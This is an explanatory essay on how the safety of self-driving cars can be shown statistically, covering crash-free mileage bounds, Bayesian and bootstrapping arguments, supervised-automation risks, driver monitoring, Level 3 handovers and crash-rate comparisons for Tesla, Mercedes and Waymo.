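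Suppose a fleet has injury crashes at an average rate of r per mile. If the rate is constant and the crashes are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−rn). To find the worst rate that is still believable after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which so lucky a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

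This is the 95 per cent upper limit. It applies to future driving only if the system and its conditions stay the same.

California requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a driverless test. If a car completes those miles without an injury crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is still 60 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark on Waymo's online safety hub is 3.77 for the city streets where its cars drive, so a car with a clean record could still have injury crashes about sixteen times as often as the average human driver. A car that only matched the benchmark would have an 83 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and even a car with ten times the benchmark rate would have a 15 per cent chance.

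| Target | Rate | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark, any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles |
| Human benchmark, serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| US road deaths | About 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft function | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

One crash raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. A fleet with one injury crash therefore needs nearly 1.3 million miles, instead of 0.8 million, to match the first benchmark.

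*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used this reasoning to argue that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone. To show that their death rate was no higher than the US rate the report used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's whole fleet at the time was 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million automated miles. Estimating the rate itself to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

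Waymo had driven 271 million rider-only miles by June 2026, so those distances no longer look so remote. But it drove them largely by running a taxi service, which is consistent with the argument that nobody could collect such evidence before release. Waymo says it still has too few miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. The 275 million figure also assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

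The aviation target is even harder to reach. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate three billion hours. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) notes that Western aviation regulators instead accept evidence of careful development for software. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good engineering and independent checks that include statistical testing. This is possible partly because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so each layer usually has a less extreme target.

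### Why a small stage still helps

A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about six weeks, but this would put 10,000 unproven cars on the road. The expected harm in a stage is the rate multiplied by the exposure:

expected injury crashes = crashes per mile × miles driven

A developer can control how many miles a new system drives while its crash rate is still unknown. Suppose the system has injury crashes at ten times the human benchmark rate. In a stage of 50,000 miles, it would have about two injury crashes on average, with an 85 per cent chance of at least one. If the company had started with 1,000 cars driving 50,000 miles each, it would have had nearly 1,900.

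A rarer fault may well get through the gate unnoticed, but the clean record limits how much harm it is likely to do in the next stage. After n miles without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 3/n per mile, or three expected crashes over another n miles. If the next stage is ten times as long, the limit is 30 crashes. If the company goes from 50,000 miles straight to 50 million, the limit is 3,000, while human drivers would have about 190 over the same distance.

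A gate's requirements should therefore depend on how much larger the next stage is than the last, but California's mileage rule is the same regardless of fleet size.

### Counting what was known beforehand

The 3/n limit uses no evidence from before the car reaches the road. In practice a developer will already have results from simulations, track tests and checks of the car's safety systems, and Bayesian statistics can take these into account. The assessor begins with a *prior*, which gives a probability for each possible crash rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

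Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. If they fill the gaps with a mathematically convenient curve, that choice can strongly affect the answer when the record contains few or no crashes. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a belief the assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of being 80 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

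Bishop and colleagues report that prior confidence in the cars can reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that the cars' death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it is no higher than the human rate. The least favourable prior gives a 90 per cent chance that the cars' rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above the human rate, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in the cars' favour. The chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is 99 per cent at the lower rate and 47 per cent at the higher one. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence.

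The classical 95 per cent describes how unlikely the record would be if the car were bad, while the Bayesian 95 per cent is the probability that the car is good, given the record and the prior. The saving comes almost entirely from the assessor's initial confidence. By the same arithmetic, an assessor who started at 50 per cent would need about 273 million miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineering mailing list by one of the researchers behind this work, says that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on confidence before the driving starts.

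That initial confidence can be badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Even a modest doubt about a very good safety analysis can greatly raise the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) imagines an analysis that puts the risk of an accident at one in ten million per mission, with a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Safe operation reduces that doubt fairly quickly, because a system with a one-in-a-hundred risk would probably have an accident within a few hundred missions.

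### Bootstrapping

This suggests a way to grow a fleet without first proving that it will be safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for a new type of aircraft. Airbus's A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, but testing before certification might provide only about a thousand, too few to support a prediction about tens of millions. At first, however, the regulator needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass safely, that record supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet.

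Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how fast the fleet can grow. In their simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If that probability is 90 per cent, a period without a mishap supports 94 per cent confidence that the next period will also have none, even with five times as much driving.

The worst case is a fault of middling frequency, because a common fault would probably have appeared already and a very rare one would probably stay hidden in the next period too. Here, that means a fault that causes a mishap, on average, once in 2.7 times the distance driven so far. It would have had a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden until now and would have an 84 per cent chance of appearing in the next period. Since the initial chance of any fault was only 10 per cent, the overall risk of a mishap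 in the next period is about 6 per cent.

For the first few months of testing, confidence that a car has a very low accident rate has almost the same effect in the calculation as confidence that it has no faults, which an assessor could hardly have about a car for public roads. Bishop and colleagues suppose that the assessor is 80 per cent confident of a rate below one accident per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10 per cent chance of an accident in each step. Each accident-free record then supports three times as much further driving. For example, one car could drive for the first month, three cars for the second and nine for the third. If the fleet completes those 13 car-months without an accident, its record supports another 39, or a little over four months with the same nine cars.

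A regulator might reasonably consider a 10 per cent risk too high. At 5 per cent, the same initial belief would support slightly less driving than the fleet had already done, so expansion would be much slower. A growing fleet also uses up the allowance sooner. If cars join at a steady rate, an allowance of five times the past driving lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the rollout so far.

The simplest version of bootstrapping fails after a single accident, because a system that has had one cannot be free of faults. Rejecting the argument is sensible when the accident comes early. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But even a car that meets the target has about a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident in its first 10 million kilometres. Zhao and colleagues' method for estimating accident rates can handle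 a few accidents, but Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended bootstrapping to do so. They consider bootstrapping best suited to a road vehicle's first months, or to the whole life of something like a driverless lorry in a mine, where the task and surroundings hardly change.

### When the next stage is different

All these calculations assume that the next miles will resemble the last, whereas the purpose of a new stage is usually to change something.

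Miles driven with a safety driver are limited evidence of how safely a car will drive without one. If the safety driver brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes the same point about an automatic safety monitor, noting that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Working out what would have happened requires a model of how other road users would have reacted. A crash-free record with a safety driver is therefore evidence about the software and the driver together. To use it for the next stage, the developer has to count each intervention that prevented a crash as a crash.

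How much a stage can prove also depends on how detailed its records are. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how often the system braked for nothing and how often it failed to brake. They show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

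A safety record from one stage is weaker evidence about the next when the roads or weather change, because the car meets different hazards, or the same hazards more often. Waymo says on its safety hub that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Its 271 million miles are therefore little direct help in predicting how safely its cars would drive during a snowy week in Denver, and its crash rates on city streets are weak evidence about freeways, where it has driven far less.

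Insurers face this problem whenever a robotaxi company enters a new city, because they have to set a price before there are any local claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The model estimates each city's risk by combining its own record with the average across cities. Even with this much data, the city's own record received a weight of only 12 to 46 per cent. Jang also tried to learn which cities resemble one another, since central Phoenix may have more in common with central Austin than with its own suburbs. But Jang estimates that a company would have to operate in about twelve cities before the data could show that using these similarities improved the predictions.

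Software updates divide the evidence further. If a fleet drives 1.2 million miles in a year without an injury crash, the upper limit on its injury crash rate is 2.5 per million miles. If the company releases new software every month and treats each version as a new system, each version has only 100,000 miles and an upper limit of 30 per million. Waymo combines its releases and says that splitting them would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but a new release could still be worse than the one before, and Waymo relies on its checks before release to catch that.

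Failures can also be correlated, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for a simple form of this, in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Bishop and colleagues think independence is a tolerable approximation if mishaps are rare. That seems fair for one car's successive trips, but less so for events that affect the whole fleet at once, such as the San Francisco power cut that stranded Waymo's cars in December 2025. A million miles driven without a power cut provide no direct evidence of how the cars handle one. For such hazards, the number of power cuts or storms the fleet has encountered matters more than the number of miles it has driven.

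### Carrying evidence across a change

A developer need not discard its old record after every change. Bishop and colleagues note that if a change has certainly not made the system less safe, the developer can count the earlier miles as the new version's, and any error will be on the side of caution. In practice, nobody can be certain that a change has not made the system less safe.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) analyses the case where an assessor is only fairly sure that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. In its example, a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor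 is also 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000 in summer.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the method supports 84.4 per cent confidence. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a record from an earlier stage can count as partial evidence for the next.

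This argument works best when conditions get easier, but rollouts usually move from easier conditions to harder ones. A company with a long record in San Francisco could use it to support a service in Phoenix, which is easier to drive in, but Waymo started in Phoenix. To argue from easy streets to hard ones, a company would need a defensible estimate of how much harder the new conditions are, and it would probably have to collect most of its evidence in the new place.

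### What simulation and scenario tests can add

Simulation can produce dangerous situations on demand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose two tests that an outside body could run without seeing inside the software. One resembles a driving-licence test and checks how the car handles set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, at several levels of difficulty. They think basic competence deserves more attention than it gets, citing a study in which more than 90 per cent of autonomous-vehicle crashes were not preceded by unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour.

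The other test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic by *importance sampling*. Suppose a dangerously close cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads. The simulator can make it happen in one of every ten, a thousand times as often, and then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an unbiased estimate of the rate in the simulated traffic without billions of simulated miles. But if the traffic model has too few close cut-ins, or its drivers react too well, the estimate will be precise but wrong. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues said that software simulation cannot expose hardware failures or delays, so they also test with real components and whole vehicles.

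Scenario tests can also draw on real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests give useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to study early in a rollout, but they do not cover crashes that the software might have and a human would not. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which Salako and Muhammad cite, calls for firmer rules on when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk and how to support claims that a simulation is realistic.

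A short road stage can help test a simulator's accuracy. If the simulator predicts that a car will brake hard once every 500 miles, a 50,000-mile stage should contain about 100 such events, enough to measure the rate to within about 20 per cent. A large mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the simulator's crash estimates as well. A match is less conclusive, because a simulator can predict hard braking accurately and still be wrong about crashes. For a similar reason, Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a falling rate of disengagements, since software that disengages less often in ordinary driving may be no better at avoiding rare fatal crashes.

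## The stages in which a person must supervise

Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 99 per cent of them. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers cut the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80 per cent, one gets through every 50,000 miles and the risk has doubled. Software that made one mistake every million miles would be safer than both, even if the driver caught none. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general condition. A middle stage is riskier than the one before it when the share of mistakes that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of mistakes falls.

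### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in factories and power plants long before ordinary cars could steer themselves. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which often include emergencies. The operator's skills then fade from lack of practice, even though emergencies demand more skill than normal operation.

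An operator who suddenly takes over also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. Watching the plant closely would help, but laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but someone then has to notice if it fails.

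Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly take manual control or practice in a simulator, and that systems shut down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Her paper was mainly an argument, but later experiments largely support it. In 2014 researchers combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Only about half the experiments measured performance after a failure. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which is roughly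 the boundary between EASA's Levels 1A and 1B. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Studies of people in real cars are therefore better evidence about driving.

### Attention after weeks at the wheel

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed 20 volunteers who drove borrowed cars for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or letting go of the wheel, while using the system as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving without it. Ten drivers are a small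 sample, but the change over time matters because a short test drive would not have been long enough to show it.

Another MIT team, Morando and colleagues (2021), studied 290 times that Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's Level 2 motorway system. The drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards.

Some results are less worrying. Fridman and colleagues, also at MIT, analysed about 323,000 miles of driving in 21 Teslas and found in 2019 that drivers generally stayed alert enough to deal with tricky situations. One explanation is that Autopilot at the time made mistakes often enough to keep drivers wary. If so, the finding would not apply to better software. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked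 away from the road much more often with partial automation, and others did not.

Watching the road may not be enough either. Victor and colleagues at Volvo (2018) had drivers supervise a nearly perfect system on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the system did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to deal with the object. An obstacle right after half an hour of flawless driving is an unusually harsh test, but it is also when a supervisor is most needed.

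### What driver monitoring can correct

The simplest monitors sense whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. Better ones use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly strong warnings and may eventually slow down or lock the driver out of the system. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor and only one, on the Lexus LS, acceptable.

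Warnings change drivers' behaviour, but not always in the intended way. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to nudge the wheel quickly enough to stop the warnings from escalating, but also how long they could look away or do something else before the next one.

Tesla's monitoring has received the most official scrutiny. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to check, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact.

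In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads. In a filing that NHTSA quotes, the company accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99 per cent, had received the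 update by January 2026. That figure does not show whether the update keeps drivers attentive, and it is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion on that point.

NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving, Tesla's door-to-door Level 2 system. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars over traffic violations and crashes. In March 2026 it stepped up another, covering 3.2 million cars, into how the system performs in poor visibility. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine whether the software detects when its cameras no longer provide a clear view and how it alerts drivers, who depend entirely on that alert if they have stopped watching.

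Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress wrote to the US transportation secretary in September about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos dated from 2026. The representative asked whether NHTSA had tested the driver monitoring on people who wear hats or sunglasses or who block the camera. The videos cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but they suggest that some drivers can still defeat or outlast the safeguards.

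China has required a more direct remedy. In August 2026, Tesla announced a recall there to add driver monitoring inside the cabin, according to Hilotin's *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*. Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026) describes the monitoring fault as separate from the door-handle defect that prompted a second recall.

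### A Level 3 handover, second by second

A Level 3 driver does not have to watch the road, so the hard part is resuming driving. For motorway systems, UN Regulation 157 sets the timing of this handover and requires the car to keep checking that the person is available while it drives itself. Each check must use at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, from the previous 30 seconds.

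A car in Germany might be travelling at 95 kilometres per hour (about 26 metres per second) while the person in the driver's seat watches a film. Heavy rain then begins, which is outside the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate.

| Time after the request | The car | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sounds an alert, asks the person to take over and keeps driving | Still has the film in mind |
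| 1 to 3 seconds | Keeps driving | Looks up, finds the wheel and pedals, and may take over |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Adds a stronger warning, such as tugs on the seat belt | May still be working out what is wrong |
| 10 seconds | Has covered about 260 metres, and can start braking with its hazard lights on | Can still take over |
| About 17 seconds | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | Is sitting in a stationary car, possibly in a live lane |

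If a severe fault leaves the car unable to continue, it can begin the stop at once instead of waiting the ten seconds.

Ten seconds is much longer than the mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds that Zhang and colleagues (2019) found across 129 studies, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Most of these studies used simulators and an urgent request, which makes people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) told 26 simulator drivers to take over when they felt ready, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers would have missed the ten-second limit, although they might have moved faster in an emergency.

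A driver can also take over quickly but drive badly. When Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Bainbridge's operators had the same difficulty, since they could hold the controls without knowing what had been happening. In the rain on the motorway, the person could take over after three seconds, well within the rule, and still be driving badly half a minute later.

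Level 3 has one advantage over Level 2. The car must detect when it needs help and keep driving while it waits, whereas a Level 2 driver may get no warning. The safety of a Level 3 system therefore depends heavily on whether it detects every situation it cannot handle.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Three established car makers have sold or leased Level 3 cars to the public, but by late 2026 none still offered the feature on the models that introduced it.

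| Car | Introduced | Top speed in Level 3 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | Honda leased 100 of them and then ended the model |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | Germany, 2022; US, late 2023 | 95 km/h in Germany, 40 mph (64 km/h) in the US | Mercedes left it off the 2026 versions |
| BMW 7 Series | Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | BMW left it off the 2026 facelift |

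Mercedes' Drive Pilot was the only system for private cars in the United States that let drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. It worked there only in California and Nevada. It also needed heavy motorway traffic, daylight, good weather and a road that Mercedes had mapped in detail, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Buyers paid €5,000 to €9,000 for it in Germany or $2,500 a year in the United States.

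Mercedes' plans have changed more than once. In February 2026 the trade publication WardsAuto reported that the company was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour (130 kilometres per hour). By November, 凤凰网 reported, Mercedes' technology chief was saying that the company would improve its Level 2 systems and then go straight to Level 4, with production cars some time after 2030.

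BMW said it dropped Level 3 because of weak demand, but it is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Its supervised alternative allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 kilometres per hour for a fraction of the price (S&P Global Mobility, 2026). Buyers seem to have preferred a system that does more of the driving, even though they have to watch it.

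The withdrawals are poor evidence that Level 3 is dangerous, because the companies blamed narrow conditions, complicated regulation and lack of interest, not crashes. A good safety record would not have proved much either, with so few cars driving so slowly. The replacement could even make inattention a bigger problem. Drive Pilot was designed to cope when drivers stopped watching the road, while a hands-off Level 2 system leaves their hands just as idle but still requires them to watch.

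### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than drivers have. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

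The speed readings had returned within about a minute. If the crew had kept the aircraft level and the engine power steady, they would probably have had time to sort out the problem. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. The automation had handled almost all of their high-altitude flying, so they first needed the skill in an emergency at night.

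Pilots' mental skills may fade before their skill with the controls. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the aircraft fairly well, even though some seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed. These results fit Bainbridge's point about mental skills better than her point about physical ones.

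Regulators responded mainly with training. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Later that year it issued a rule requiring airlines, by 2019, to have pilots practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator and train for unreliable speed readings. EASA also requires training in preventing and recovering from loss of control. Bainbridge warned that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, but a pilot can learn to recover from a stall whatever caused it.

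Few of these remedies are practical for car owners. Airlines can send pilots to a simulator every few months and stop them flying if they fail. A person who buys a Level 2 car may never read the manual, and will get less practice driving as the car improves.

### Should developers skip the middle?

Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, tried the middle stage and gave it up because of how people behaved in the cars. Around 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The employees promised to pay attention the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them, but one of them, while travelling at 65 miles per hour, turned round to look in the back for a laptop to charge his phone.

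The case for improving supervised cars gradually is partly commercial. Mercedes sells its Level 2 system now, and told WardsAuto that it had designed the sensors and central computer for higher levels too. The main additions for Level 3 would be backup systems for steering, braking and power. Customers thus pay for much of the development. A company with millions of cars on the road can also record rare situations in far more places than a small test fleet could visit. An attentive driver will prevent some of the crashes the software would have caused.

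Tesla has followed this route furthest. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with Cybercabs that have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla started with a small number of cars and planned to add vehicles and cities gradually. A later notice, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000. The notice opened a review of a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed past schools, and listed no crashes connected with the complaint.

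Tesla's driverless cars in Austin show that the gradual route can lead to a car with no driver, which sceptics once doubted. Waymo got there much sooner and had been carrying the public without a driver for almost six years by then. This comparison does not settle the dispute, because the companies also chose different sensors, maps and business models. Tesla's result also does not answer Google's objection, which was about what might happen to people in supervised cars before the driver could be removed.

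The two sides disagree more about who should supervise than about supervision itself. Waymo still uses supervisors when it tests its cars, but only its own trained staff. This arrangement can also fail, as it did in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had spent much of the trip looking at a phone. But an employer can put a second person in the car, shorten shifts and end the stage once the software no longer needs a supervisor. A car maker that sells a supervised system to the public has far less control over the supervision, which may last for the life of the car.

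That is a good reason to reserve the riskiest part of the middle stage for trained staff. Supervised cars for the public are easier to defend if the maker monitors drivers more closely each time it improves the software, since drivers are most likely to relax then. Competition pushes makers to do the opposite, because buyers find frequent warnings annoying and a car that drives well seems to need them less.

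## Crash and accident rates as automation has spread

American crash records show a clear benefit from automatic emergency braking but little or none from partial automation (Level 2). Driverless cars have a much better record, but nearly all of it comes from Waymo.

### Emergency braking and partial automation

Emergency braking combined with a collision warning cuts the risk of a rear-end crash by up to half, according to studies cited in Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024). Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, so researchers have to work out what the automation adds. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars of the same models with different equipment. IIHS (2024) reports the results for claims over damage to other people's property, compared with cars that had none of these features.

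| Equipment | Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | BMW and Mini, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further benefit | 25% fewer claims |
| The same, plus lane centring (Level 2) | No further benefit | No further benefit |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, seems to help in the BMWs. But Cicchino found that BMWs with this feature also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds. The effects of the two systems cannot be separated in the claims data.

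Insurance claims also include many minor low-speed collisions on roads where few people use partial automation. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, first on motorways and then on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

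Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those with Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, had 62 per cent fewer. But ProPILOT's apparent benefit was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on, as on fast ones. The difference was also greatest after dark, and the cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. BMW's system made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes on either kind of road. HLDI had concluded from early insurance claims that ProPILOT was preventing crashes, but later studies did not support that conclusion.

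The claims and police reports don't show whether a driver had switched the system on before the crash. The cars are also old, and newer systems may do better, though there is little evidence of that so far. Cicchino cites a 2022 comparison by Leslie and colleagues that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

Tesla has published lower crash rates for driving with Autopilot than without it, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile. In 2021 American interstates carried 26 per cent of traffic and had 10 per cent of crashes, so a mile on an interstate had about a third of the crash risk of a mile elsewhere. When Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type in 2024, the gap narrowed. Raw crash counts mislead in the other direction, by making Teslas look worse. Most Level 2 crash reports to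 NHTSA concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of the fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

Partial automation may prevent some crashes and cause others, leaving the total about the same. None of this evidence establishes that it makes cars more dangerous.

### Waymo against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety hub, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes, and include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

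| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The result does not depend on luck, even though three serious crashes is a small number. If the true average over this distance were nine, the reduction would still be 84 per cent.

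Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and human drivers' crashes from police records. The human benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways. Within each city, Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, because human crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.

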